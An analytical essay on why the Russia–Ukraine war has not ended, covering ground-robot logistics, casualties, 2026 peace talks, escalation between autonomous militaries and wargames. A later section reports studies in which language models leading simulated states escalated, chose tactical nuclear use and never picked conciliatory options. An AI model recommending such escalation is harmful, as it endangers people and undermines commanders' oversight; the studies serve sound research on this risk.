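The United States could stop bombing Yemen without losing anything it regarded as vital. Ukraine can't stop fighting so easily because the war is on its own territory, and the Russian government has staked a great deal on keeping what it has taken. Both armies also use far more uncrewed systems than any army did before 2022, so the war is the closest thing to a test of how machine losses affect the ending of a high-stakes war.

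The test has two weaknesses. The war isn't over, so the test can show only why no settlement has come yet. Soldiers are also still dying in very large numbers, which makes it hard to tell what the machines have changed. Only the negotiations are direct evidence about war termination, because figures on robots and casualties describe how the two sides fight.

### What the robots do

Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted 7,511 ground robot missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. The number rose every month, and the total for the eight months was 111,377.

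Most of these robots carried supplies or wounded soldiers. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, reports that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion dedicated to ground robots, about 95 percent of robot tasks are logistics or evacuation and only 2 percent are combat. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons of supplies in January 2025 and 300 tons in January 2026, and the brigade says robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations. In the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, robots make up to 90 percent of deliveries. Both units rely on robots unusually heavily, so these figures probably overstate how much the army as a whole depends on them.

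The robots took over the last few kilometres before the front because aerial drones had made that stretch so dangerous. Trucks can bring ammunition and water to distribution points in the rear, but smaller vehicles and then soldiers on foot used to carry them the rest of the way, in view of Russian drones. Some soldiers have had to walk as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions. In March 2026, near Pokrovsk, commanders judged one route too exposed for an ordinary vehicle and sent a robot to collect a wounded soldier. It travelled about 12 kilometres each way in 12 hours. A drone hit it and its operators briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived.

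A few robots do the work of infantry. *'Not 300 but almost'* (Amir, 2026) describes one that held a position for 45 days, working two days at a time. The largest operation so far to rely on ground robots was Vivaldi, a Ukrainian offensive near the eastern town of Lyman. It retook more than 176 square kilometres in September and October 2026, according to *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* ("The first assault in history using only robots"), published by the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал (2026). Mykola Zinkevych, who commands a unit of assault robots, said that machines handled up to 80 percent of the operation's supply and 90 percent of its evacuation, and replaced about 6,000 infantry. The 6,000 figure refers to work done, not lives saved, and Zinkevych has an obvious incentive to give a high number.

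### Six robots for one soldier

One Ukrainian soldier spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. Bidochko reports that the army lost six ground robots trying to reach him before a seventh brought him back alive after a 64-kilometre mission. She accepts that this looks disastrous by the usual measures of attrition, but thinks it was justified given the danger of sending rescue teams over the same ground.

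The decision to send a seventh robot gives a rough idea of how commanders value a life relative to machines. Suppose they thought each robot had a one in seven chance of getting through. Sending another then had a six in seven chance of losing a robot and a one in seven chance of saving the man, so it was worthwhile if they valued his life at more than six robots. They probably valued it far more highly, since nothing suggests that they were close to giving up.

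With the same odds, rescue teams of four would have lost 24 people, on average, before one team succeeded. No sensible commander would order that, so the alternative was to leave the soldier where he was. The robots saved one life, but it would be wrong to credit them with sparing 24 others. The same caution applies to the monthly totals, because without robots, soldiers would have made some of those trips less often or not at all.

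The episode also shows why machine losses are weak evidence of resolve. Almost any army with robots to spare would have sent the seventh robot. The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* describes each one as "a hunk of iron sent to do the job". Russia can infer from the wrecks that Ukraine values its soldiers, but not how many of them it would sacrifice to keep a town.

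### An assault without infantry

In November 2026, reports described a Ukrainian attack near Lyman by 28 ground robots and no soldiers. According to 24 Канал, 18 robots carried pairs of anti-tank launchers, two carried automatic grenade launchers to suppress Russian fire, and eight carried explosives to blow up in the trenches. Russian sources said large numbers of small attack drones and air-dropped bombs stopped the advance. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, agrees that the Russian drones won.

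24 Канал's claim that this was the first assault by robots alone is doubtful. *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026) describes an attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024 that used dozens of ground robots and aerial drones, and Bidochko credits Ukraine's Khartiia unit with a fully robotic operation around the same time. In all these cases, people operated the machines from a distance. The robots near Lyman were attacking trenches with Russian soldiers in them, so the battle wasn't purely between machines.

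Axe argues that the defeat won't matter much because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. Even in a stock of only 10,000, 28 robots are less than 0.3 percent. Bargaining theory would also predict little effect. Both sides learned that massed drones can stop a robot platoon in the open, but neither gained much reason to change its terms.

Losing one platoon, whether of machines or soldiers, would hardly have moved either government towards a deal, though. If 28 Ukrainian soldiers had died in the attack instead, that would have been less than half a day's average losses in this war. The difference between machines and soldiers should matter over months, because an army that has lost thousands of soldiers may have nobody to replace them, whereas replacing thousands of robots depends on production.

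### A partly automated war is still deadly

The CSIS report *Russia's Grinding War in Ukraine* (January 2026) estimated that as many as 325,000 Russian soldiers and between 100,000 and 140,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died by the end of 2025. In February 2026, President Zelensky put Ukraine's official count at 55,000 dead and said that many more soldiers were missing. The current totals must be higher, since the fighting has continued for most of another year.

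Drones cause most of these losses. Roman Kostenko, a senior member of the defence committee in Ukraine's parliament, said in early 2025 that they accounted for about 70 percent of all deaths and injuries on both sides. His figure is an estimate, and nobody has good data on what killed each soldier, but it fits how both armies now behave. They spread out, dig in and avoid moving in daylight so that drones don't find them.

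So machines both spare soldiers and kill them, and more robot missions don't necessarily mean fewer deaths. Suppose a unit makes 100 supply trips a week on foot, each with a 1 percent chance that a soldier dies, so it loses one soldier a week on average. Robots then take over 75 of the trips, but more enemy drones raise the risk on the remaining 25 to 4 percent. The unit still loses one soldier a week, but without the robots it would lose four. Anyone who looked only at casualties would miss that the robots were saving three lives a week.

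Ukraine's government is deliberately using machines to lower the country's human losses and raise Russia's, which should move the settlement range in Ukraine's favour. In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, set a target of killing 50,000 Russian soldiers a month, mainly with drones.

### Strikes on cities and power stations

Civilian losses have grown too. The United Nations monitoring mission in Ukraine confirmed 2,514 civilian deaths and 12,142 injuries in 2025, the worst year since 2022. Deaths from short-range drones, which mostly hit people living near the front, more than doubled from the year before. Russia has attacked the energy system every winter of the war, and in January 2026 its strikes left thousands of apartment buildings in Kyiv without heating in freezing weather.

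Casualty counts leave out some of the harm. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026) reports that air raid alerts disrupted shopping malls for a record third of their opening hours in October. At the start of December, Russia was attacking Kyiv daily.

These attacks fit Gartzke's prediction that automation will shift harm towards civilians, but the timing suggests other causes. Russia began its campaign against the power grid in October 2022, when Ukraine had hardly any ground robots, and far more civilians died in 2022 than in any year since. A simpler explanation for the recent increase is that Russia now builds many more long-range drones and missiles, which makes attacking cities easier. If so, machines would still be partly responsible, but because they are a cheap way to bomb cities rather than because they had replaced people on the battlefield.

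One could test Gartzke's version by checking whether attacks on civilians have risen most near the brigades that rely most on robots. But Russia chooses its long-range targets from across the whole country, and towns near those brigades might suffer more simply because the brigades are fighting hardest.

### A truce that held and talks that didn't settle anything

American-brokered negotiations stalled over territory in February 2026. Ynet's *Putin meets Witkoff and Kushner in Moscow* (2026) reports that President Trump's envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, returned to the Kremlin in September to revive them.

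The first result was a local ceasefire at Oleshky, a city in the Kherson region that Russia has occupied since 2022. By the autumn its residents had no food, electricity or safe way out, according to Meduza's *Russia, Ukraine agree to ceasefire to evacuate Oleshky residents* (2026). The truce ran from October 27 until November 1. The two countries' human rights commissioners organised the evacuation together, with Melania Trump as mediator, according to The Insider's *Ceasefire takes effect in Russian-occupied Oleshky ahead of planned civilian evacuation* (2026). She later said that nearly 800 people had left the city, where more than 24,000 lived before the invasion.

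The truce seems to have held. On October 30 Ukraine's commissioner reported 75 hours of quiet, and h.ua's *Українська делегація евакуює цивільних з Олешок завдяки локальному перемир'ю* (2026), a summary of Ukrainian news coverage, mentions no violations up to then. It cites Oleksiy Melnyk, a Ukrainian security analyst, who considers this the first ceasefire of the war that Moscow really observed. Other Ukrainian commentators suspected the Kremlin was mainly trying to improve relations with Washington.

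On November 2, the day after the truce expired, Russian bombs hit a school that was handing out humanitarian aid in Komyshuvakha, in the neighbouring Zaporizhzhia region. CNA's *Ukraine says Russian strikes dash peace progress hopes after 24 killed* (2026) gives an early toll. A day later, The Insider's *Death toll from Russian strike on humanitarian aid distribution site* (2026) reported 31 confirmed dead and dozens missing. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Killed 72 in Airstrikes on Ukrainian Aid Hub* gives the final toll as 72 and reports that Russia struck the site nine more times during the two-week search for victims.

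The ceasefire had covered a different place and had already ended, so the attack didn't break it. But the attack does show how little the truce committed either side to. Russia could keep its word at Oleshky without losing ground, since nobody was about to capture the city that week. Russian and Ukrainian negotiators still met in Abu Dhabi eight days after the attack.

Those were their first peace talks in nine months. *Russia and Ukraine say some progress made at talks* (Rouhana, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed on a large release of prisoners and little else. Vladimir Putin was demanding all of Donbas, the eastern region made up of Donetsk and Luhansk, and Ukraine refused to surrender the part it still holds. Meduza's *Russia–Ukraine peace talks conclude in Abu Dhabi with prisoner exchange agreement* (2026) reports that Kushner called territory the hardest issue but saw significant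 progress on security guarantees for Ukraine. The head of the Ukrainian delegation said much the same without giving details. Russia also wants guarantees for itself, and its chief negotiator, Vladimir Medinsky, said the whole European security system was sick. American officials said that the two sides didn't trust each other. Ukraine nevertheless suggested that a deal was possible by the New Year.

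By early December that looked very unlikely. Ukrainian, European and American officials met on December 4 to agree on a common position (Fenbert, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*, 2026). On the same day Britain and France accused Russia of stalling. After a private briefing by the American envoys, Senator Chris Coons had the impression that they had no plan. On December 7 the Kremlin said that no further three-way talks were planned before the end of the year, but denied that the process had stalled (Xinhua, *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end*, 2026).

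This resembles the pattern Min found in wars since 1945, in which outsiders are good at getting governments to talk but much less good at getting them to settle. It also doesn't show whether Russia is negotiating insincerely, because a government that wanted a deal on its own terms and thought time was on its side would behave much like one that wanted no deal at all.

### Why the war goes on

At least four explanations are plausible, and they predict somewhat different things.

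| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper losses | A side compromises less as machines replace its soldiers | The same deadlock before automation, or between sides still losing many people |
| Slow learning about resolve | Each side holds out because it thinks the other may give way | Both sides already believe the other will fight on |
| Commitment problems | Talks stick on guarantees, monitoring and land that affects future strength | Both sides accept the guarantees and still can't agree |
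| Leaders' domestic incentives | Leaders refuse terms that would suit their country but endanger them | A new leader makes the same demands |

The deadlock over Donbas is the most important fact about the negotiations, but it is little help in choosing between these explanations because it fits all of them. Ukraine might refuse to leave because robots have made the fighting more bearable, because it expects Russia to tire first, because the land would help Russia in a later attack, or because Ukrainians would turn on a president who gave it up.

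Lower human losses seem the weakest of the four as a general explanation. Ukraine was refusing to give up territory well before it had many ground robots, and Ukrainians in the July 2022 experiment were already rejecting concessions no matter how many people would die. Russia has lost more soldiers than Ukraine, but its demands have stayed about as large, which suggests that heavy human losses don't reliably produce concessions.

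Robots could also prolong the war by helping the side that is short of soldiers to hold out. For example, a hypothetical army that has 60,000 infantry, loses 5,000 a month and recruits 3,000 would run out in 30 months. If robots took over the most dangerous supply trips and cut its losses to 4,000 a month, it would last 60 months. An enemy waiting for it to collapse would have to wait twice as long, and might no longer be sure that the collapse would come.

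This is a change in capability more than in the pain of fighting. If robots merely made losses easier to bear, they would prolong a war that both sides might be better off ending. But if they stop one army from running out of people, they prolong the war by preventing a conquest, and the shorter war would have ended on the invader's terms. They might even bring a settlement closer, if Russia concludes that Ukraine won't run out of soldiers. It is hard to say how much of this has happened. Zinkevych's 6,000 infantry would greatly help one corps, but Ukraine's front is more than 1,000 kilometres long.

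After nearly five years, it is hard to believe that either government still thinks the other cares little about the outcome. Slow learning about resolve may seem more plausible because so many of the losses are now machines, but each side has also seen the other accept more deaths than a bluffer would tolerate.

The remaining doubts are mostly about endurance. Ukraine depends on foreign money and weapons, and its suppliers aren't losing soldiers, so Russia can learn very little from the battlefield about how long they will continue. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says No New Ukraine Peace Talks Are Planned Before New Year*, notes that Zelensky plans to ask for more military aid after January 3, when a Democrat-controlled Congress that is expected to be sympathetic takes office. Both sides may want to see what it does before they change their terms. Learning would then be slow because it depends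 on elections and budgets abroad, and robots would have little to do with the delay.

Russia should also have learned from battlefield results. During Operation Vivaldi, the Ukrainian corps commander described Russian units surrendering in groups with their officers, and Ryan thinks the offensive probably ended a Russian plan to encircle the main fortified cities in Donetsk. In Ramsay's data, wars were more likely to end when the side that started them was losing battles. But 176 square kilometres is less than 0.2 percent of the Ukrainian land Russia holds, and the Kremlin could reasonably treat one bad autumn as only a setback.

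The negotiators' statements most directly support the commitment-problem explanation. Putin wants Ukraine to hand over the part of Donbas that contains the fortified cities, and losing them would leave Ukraine weaker if Russia attacked again. Ukraine therefore has good reason to refuse even if the land itself were not worth another year of war. *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism* (Nowakowsky, 2026) reports that Europe wants separate working groups on territory, ceasefire monitoring, security guarantees and European security. A snapback would restore sanctions automatically if Russia broke the agreement. It is meant to deter violations, but it works only if Russia expects to lose more from the sanctions than it would gain by attacking.

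The dispute over a ceasefire is also consistent with this account. On December 6 France and the three Baltic states called for an immediate ceasefire so that talks could begin. The Kremlin says the aim should be peace, not a temporary truce, according to РБК's *Четыре страны НАТО выступили с призывом к России по Украине* (2026). Russia has reason to fear a pause if Ukraine would use it to build robots faster than Russia can build the drones that destroy them. But a government that thought it was winning, or that wanted to keep up the pressure on Ukrainian cities, would also reject a truce.

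Two facts fit this explanation less well. The negotiators in Abu Dhabi reported progress on guarantees but none on territory, though better guarantees should make territory easier to discuss. Nobody published any details, so the progress may have been smaller than they claimed. The two armies also kept an agreement at Oleshky, with a mediator but no outside force to police it. Distrust evidently doesn't rule out every deal, though keeping a six-day truce over a place neither side is about to attack is much easier than permanently giving up a line of fortresses.

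The remaining possible obstacle is the leaders themselves. After the Abu Dhabi talks, Medinsky said that "every inch of our land will be returned to Russia". Russia's constitution has listed four partly occupied Ukrainian regions as Russian since 2022, which makes it awkward for Putin to settle for less. Ukraine's constitution allows a change to its territory only by referendum. Both provisions work somewhat like tying-hands signals, and they may now be blocking compromises that the leaders would otherwise consider. Weisiger's finding that new leaders are more likely to end wars that are going badly also suggests that the leaders are an obstacle, since both countries still have the presidents they had in February 2022.

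Domestic politics may also explain why such heavy Russian losses have had so little effect. Russia has filled its ranks largely with volunteers from poorer regions, attracted by large signing bonuses, and has avoided another mass call-up since 2022. When one of these volunteers dies, the government has to spend money and find a replacement, but it faces relatively little political trouble, so for a leader making decisions about the war, the death isn't very different from the loss of a machine. A government can apparently limit the political damage from casualties without automation, so robots may change the behaviour of a state like Ukraine, where casualties matter a great deal to the public, more than that of a state like Russia.

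None of this can show whether Russia's president is protecting his position or honestly expects to win. The clearest test would be a change of leader in Moscow with no change at the front. If the new leader still demanded Donbas, fear of the next war or confidence in winning this one would explain the demand better than the president's wish to protect his position.

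## Escalation control between AI-enabled militaries

Human operators steer most of the robots in Ukraine and decide when to fire. Other militaries may leave more of those decisions to the machines, and their commanders may ask AI systems for advice. Both changes could affect whether a small clash escalates and whether the two sides can stop it. No two militaries of this kind have fought each other, so the evidence comes from wargames. Nearly all of it is about escalation, and hardly any of the games let players negotiate an end to a war.

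### Seven days at sea

Suppose states A and B both claim a shoal and patrol it with uncrewed ships that can fire without human approval. Over a week A loses nine ships and B loses seven. Nobody dies, and neither government attacks the other's ports or crewed vessels. On the eighth day one of B's ships fires at a damaged patrol ship, hits the repair boat beside it and kills one of A's sailors.

A real war could plausibly start with machines. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) quotes an American commander, Admiral Samuel Paparo, as wanting to fill the Taiwan Strait with uncrewed systems for a month, which "buys me the time for the rest of everything". Crewed forces would then follow, so a limit that held for the first month might not hold afterward.

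During the first week, A and B could follow the rule "sink machines, spare people" without discussing it. Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that unspoken limits in war work best when they are simple and conspicuous. For example, two armies can settle on using no gas, but not on using a little. The difference between losing an uncrewed ship and losing a sailor is equally clear, and Lin-Greenberg's experiments suggest that officers already respond more mildly to losing machines. Each side will keep to the rule as long as it would gain less from killing a crew than it would lose when the other side retaliated in kind.

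B can also infer from the rule how far it can go. If A's patrol keeps B's fishing fleet off the shoal, B can sink the patrol one ship at a time, confident that A won't kill anyone in return. Eventually A has lost the shoal without any deaths to respond to. It can then accept the loss, send people, or be the first to kill. A rule against killing therefore favours the side winning the fight between machines, and the losing side has the most reason to break it.

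A longer contest also makes a fatal accident more likely. If each day of machine fighting carries a 2 percent chance that somebody dies by mistake, the risk is 13 percent over a week and 87 percent over 100 days. Fighting for 100 days is easier to sustain when the losses are machines instead of people, so a rule that protects people well on any given day could still fail before the dispute ends.

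When the sailor dies, A has to guess whether B meant it. If A had put the daily chance of an accidental death at 2 percent and of a deliberate attack at 1 percent, the chance that this death was deliberate is one in three. An apology would hardly change that estimate, because B would apologise either way. But suppose B pulls its armed ships back for two days. B would do this after 90 percent of accidents but only 20 percent of deliberate attacks, since pulling back gives up whatever the attack gained. A's estimate then falls to 10 percent, and A has a reason to ask for compensation before it sinks a crewed vessel.

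The death might even make a settlement possible. Suppose A puts its chance of winning the shoal at 0.6, B puts A's chance at 0.5, and each expects further fighting to cost it 0.02 of the shoal's value. They can't agree, because the gap of 0.1 between their estimates is larger than their combined costs of 0.04. If the death convinces both that people are now in danger and raises each side's expected cost to 0.06, the combined cost is 0.12 and they can agree. But if anger also doubles the shoal's value to A, A's cost falls to 0.03 of that value, the combined cost falls to 0.09, and they again can't agree.

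### When nobody gave the order

Signalling theory assumes that a government chose the act its enemy is trying to interpret. If B's ship fired autonomously, A learns how B's software behaves around repair boats, but perhaps nothing about what B wants. B may not know why the ship fired either. A 2020 article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, points out that people may not understand how their own machines reach decisions, let alone an enemy's.

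Lindsay applies the bargaining model to this problem and reduces it to four elements: the power to win, the costs of war, what each side demands, and uncertainty about all of these. AI can change all four, often in opposite directions, so he considers its overall effect indeterminate. For example, if both sides know that AI has made one of them stronger, the other should concede more, which makes war less likely but lets the stronger side get its way more often. But many military uses of AI depend on surprise, and the stronger side can't reveal them without helping its opponent counter them.

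Suppose secret software raises A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.65, and each side would lose 0.05 of the prize's value by fighting. B still puts A's chance at 0.5 and will concede no more than 0.55, while A expects 0.6 from fighting. If A demonstrates the software and B finds a defence, A's chance returns to 0.5. A therefore does better to say nothing and fight, or to keep fighting if the war has already begun.

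Lindsay also notes that AI can create new things to fight over. Taiwan makes many of the most advanced chips, so military demand for AI could make the island more important to the United States. With higher stakes, losing a fleet of drones would do even less to encourage a deal.

A government can still send a clear signal with autonomous weapons if it does so before they fire. If it switches them to autonomous mode in view of the enemy, it gives up the option of holding back. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, imagines a naval blockade by machines that attack any ship crossing a declared line. If the machines are reliable and the enemy knows it, the enemy should stop at the line. If they are unreliable but the enemy trusts the announcement, the bluff works until a ship crosses the line. If they are reliable but the enemy doubts it, the enemy may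 cross and start a fight that neither government wanted.

Sacks concludes that governments should test such weapons openly so that enemies believe in them. Open testing helps only if the weapon still works after the enemy has studied it, which is the difficulty in Lindsay's argument. Even then, the blockade shows only that A's machines will fire the first shot.

### Offers that arrive too late

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of "flash wars" and notes that the speed of autonomous weapons could cause unintended escalation. Speed could also make wars harder to end, because people still have to write peace offers and decide whether to accept them, however fast machines fight.

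Suppose that in the morning A has a 0.6 chance of winning the war, and that fighting on would cost each side 0.05 of the value of what is in dispute. Both sides would accept any deal that gives A a share between 0.55 and 0.65, and A proposes 0.6. B's cabinet discusses the offer all day, and by evening B's machines have won enough fights to cut A's chance to 0.45. B will now concede no more than 0.5, so it rejects the offer, even though both sides would accept a deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.5.

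In Fearon and Jin's example of uncertainty about costs, the war lasts at most about three rounds of offers, whether a round takes a month or a day. If a government needs a day for each round, three rounds take three days however fast the fighting is. In that time, an army that loses 10 machines a day loses 30, and one that loses 500 a day loses 1,500. The one advantage of fast fighting is that the two sides learn more about their relative strength between offers. They can use that knowledge best if they can pause long enough to agree on terms.

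The Sasakawa article distinguishes missile and cyber defences, which have to react faster than a person can, from loitering weapons and supply vehicles, which are slow enough for people to supervise. People therefore have the least time to intervene where two automatic systems can trigger each other.

### Telling a malfunction from a breach

In a ceasefire involving autonomous forces, the order to stop has to reach every machine, including those underwater or cut off by jamming, and the other side has to be able to see that the machines have stopped. Sacks describes a Chinese concept called "latent warfare", in which autonomous weapons wait near important targets until someone activates them. A truce that halts the visible fleet could leave those weapons in place.

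Sea mines raised a simple version of this problem in 1973. The Paris agreement required the United States to clear the mines it had laid off North Vietnam. That spring, the United States stopped clearing them for about two months, accusing North Vietnam of violating the agreement, so mine removal became another subject of bargaining.

Even reliable machines will sometimes fire by mistake. Suppose A and B each have 2,000 of them, and each machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of firing after receiving the order to stop. Together, the two fleets will fire about 12 stray shots a month, and the chance of a first week without one is 6 percent. If either side treats any shot as a breach, the ceasefire will almost certainly fail.

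A more tolerant rule leaves room for cheating. B should expect about six stray shots a month from A's machines, but nine or more would occur by chance in about 15 percent of months. A could therefore order a few deliberate attacks each month and blame the software. B also needs to know the true failure rate, which A has reason to understate when it wants to deter an attack and to overstate when it plans to cheat on a truce.

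### RAND's game in the Pacific

The best-known wargame on this subject comes from RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game set China against the United States and its allies in a future East Asia where both sides had many autonomous systems. The Sasakawa article describes the game's events.

In the wargame, China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI command system, but the carrier was so old-fashioned that this made little difference. American and Japanese ships then held an exercise with their missile defences in fully automatic mode, and China only watched. On the advice of its AI, China then sent one destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American players couldn't see the point, and the blockade failed.

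China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

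This resembles the story of A and B, except that the first deaths were deliberate. China may have thought that attacking uncrewed targets carried little risk, but the losses added up until the allies responded by killing people. The game is some evidence that restraint after one lost drone may not last through a series of losses.

RAND suggests that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, because people can stop to think and machine losses create less pressure to retaliate. It is most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. The allies were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. Yet even with people in charge, the allies were the first to kill. Those deaths were possible because China's submarine had a crew.

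In a RAND wargame, players changed how autonomous their weapons were to show resolve, and machine speed caused some unintended escalation. RAND also found that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and it expects machines to be particularly bad at recognising attempts to de-escalate, which could make wars harder to end. These findings come from one game, and different players might have produced different results. The game also stopped without a settlement, with one side declaring victory and the other considering its next attack.

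### Language models in a crisis

After the sailor's death, A's commanders might ask a language model what to do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a 2026 paper, summarises the best-known early study of how such models behave in crises, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024. In that study, five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, led imaginary countries. All five escalated, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions.

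Researchers repeated the exercise in 2026 with newer models and different designs. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had models play the leaders of two nuclear powers. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reduced conflict to a repeated choice between attacking and doing nothing. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models for one recommendation at a time. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) gave AI players a border dispute and let them write their own moves.

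| Study | Models and scale | Escalation | Could the sides negotiate an end to a war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash; 21 games | Tactical nuclear use in 95% of games | They could concede or surrender, but not agree on a settlement |
| Chupilkin | GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Sonnet and Gemini; 320 games | Attacks in 65% of games without messages or a known end date | No, the game stopped at the first attack |
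| Jensen and colleagues | Eight models; 76 escalation scenarios | A nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model | No, they chose from five options |
| League and Dawson | Unnamed AI players; a few runs of three versions | No war in two versions, nuclear use in the third | Free-form moves left room for it, but the peaceful versions never reached war |

The most worrying result for war termination is that no model in Payne's games ever chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest action the models took was returning to their starting positions, in 6.9 percent of moves. Even after nuclear actions, opponents reduced their own level of force only a quarter of the time.

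The rules encouraged some of this behavior. Whichever side escalated further in a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Conceding therefore usually moved a side closer to losing, and the rules included no peace treaty that could make it worthwhile. The games show that these models escalate when the rules reward it, but not that they would reject a reasonable settlement.

League and Dawson's runs also suggest that escalation depends on the task the AI players are given. The players found ways out of the crisis when they set their own goals, even after one side received new nuclear weapons. Nuclear war followed when the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. Other researchers attribute escalation to the models' training texts, which contain much more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson acknowledge that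 a few runs can't show which explanation is right. But if theirs is, a commander who asks how to win the shoal could get very different advice from one who asks how to end the dispute.

The advice may also change each time the commander asks. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers matched on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Actual nuclear use made up less than 2 percent of any model's answers, so most of this inconsistency was about whether to make threats.

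In a follow-up test, the researchers let models reject all the listed options and suggest their own. On arms control, where the only original options were to cooperate or not, models did this in 14 of 24 answers, proposing conditional cooperation each time. No other result in these studies comes closer to a model proposing a deal.

Small changes in the situation or wording also had large effects on escalation. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one, though the scenarios differed too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same crisis history and asked only for the final move. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulation of a dispute over Greenland, found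 that describing the situation in terms of norms greatly reduced escalation.

None of the four studies in the table had people play the same game as the models, so they can't show that models are more aggressive than human leaders would be. In CSIS's *The Coming Storm*, most of the human participants also felt drawn to escalate, though they didn't expect to gain much by it.

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) bears more directly on how wars end. It had models assess the 2026 Middle East conflict using only what was known at each date. Their early assessments predicted rapid containment, while later ones described exhaustion and a fragile de-escalation. An adviser that is too optimistic early on might encourage a government to hold out for better terms. But these models were only forecasting, and the conflict was still going on when the study appeared.

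### What governments could do

A and B could limit probing by declaring in advance how they would respond to attacks on crewed and uncrewed ships. A might say that it will strike a naval base if an attack kills anyone, and that it will strike the port that launched the attackers if it loses five uncrewed ships in a month. The second threshold stops B from sinking the whole patrol without reprisal. But it also gives B a reason to sink four ships, and it could force A into a larger fight over machines whose loss it would rather have accepted. No government appears to have published such a schedule of responses.

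Thresholds like these work only if each side can tell which ships have crews. Lights, markings or radio signals could identify them, but a navy could lie by putting the signal for "crewed" on an uncrewed ship. Accurate signals would show an enemy which ships it could sink with the least risk of escalation. Signals also wouldn't have saved the sailor on the repair boat, because B's ship was aiming at the machine next to him. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) also want governments to disclose how autonomous their weapons are, which would help an enemy judge whether a person chose an attack. Public descriptions are often too vague for that.

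Requiring human approval for escalation deals with unclear intent more directly. If a person must authorise any attack on a crewed ship, such an attack is again evidence of the government's intent. Governments have also gone further in adopting this measure than the others. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A 2012 Pentagon directive required designs for autonomous weapons to allow appropriate human oversight. China called for a United Nations ban on such weapons in 2016, but Sacks considers its position ambiguous because it has also kept developing them.

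Nobody can easily check these promises. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that "human in the loop" increasingly means a person who presses a button with little idea of what the machine is doing or why. According to the 2026 arms-control paper, no method exists for verifying that an advanced model won't recommend catastrophic escalation. Human approval is also impractical for missile defences that must react within seconds.

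Hotlines help governments handle fast escalation and accidents. In Chupilkin's games, letting the models exchange messages cut the share of games that ended in an attack from 65 to 42.5 percent, even though the messages were not binding. The United States has had a hotline with Moscow since 1963 and a defence line with Beijing since 2008. But a hotline only works if the other side answers, and when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, even though the balloon had no crew. A hotline would be more useful if a call also paused the machines for a few hours, though a losing government could then call just to gain time.

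Chupilkin's results also suggest that a truce with a known end date may collapse early. When the models knew that the game would last exactly ten periods, one of them attacked before the end in every game, because restraint would bring no benefit after the game ended. People don't always reason that way. The truce at Oleshky had a published end date and seems to have held until it expired.

For a longer ceasefire, both sides would need tested halt commands, preferably tested in front of observers who could record how many machines kept going. Each side needs that failure rate to recognise cheating. However, an enemy who learned the command could use it in wartime. A machine could instead stop by itself whenever it lost contact with its owner. The Hague Convention of 1907 set a precedent by requiring floating contact mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control.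 But applying the same rule to an autonomous fleet would let an enemy disarm it by jamming its radios.

Limits on rebuilding address the fear that a ceasefire will help the other side more. In the earlier example, B rejected a ceasefire because A would rebuild and raise its chance of winning by 0.2. A limit that held the increase to 0.08 would make the ceasefire acceptable, because the two sides would together lose 0.1 by fighting on. After the Bosnian war, the former enemies agreed in 1996 to cap their tanks, artillery and combat aircraft and to accept inspections, and destroyed thousands of weapons. Drones are harder to count, and ordinary workshops can build them. A software update could also make the permitted machines much more capable without increasing their number.

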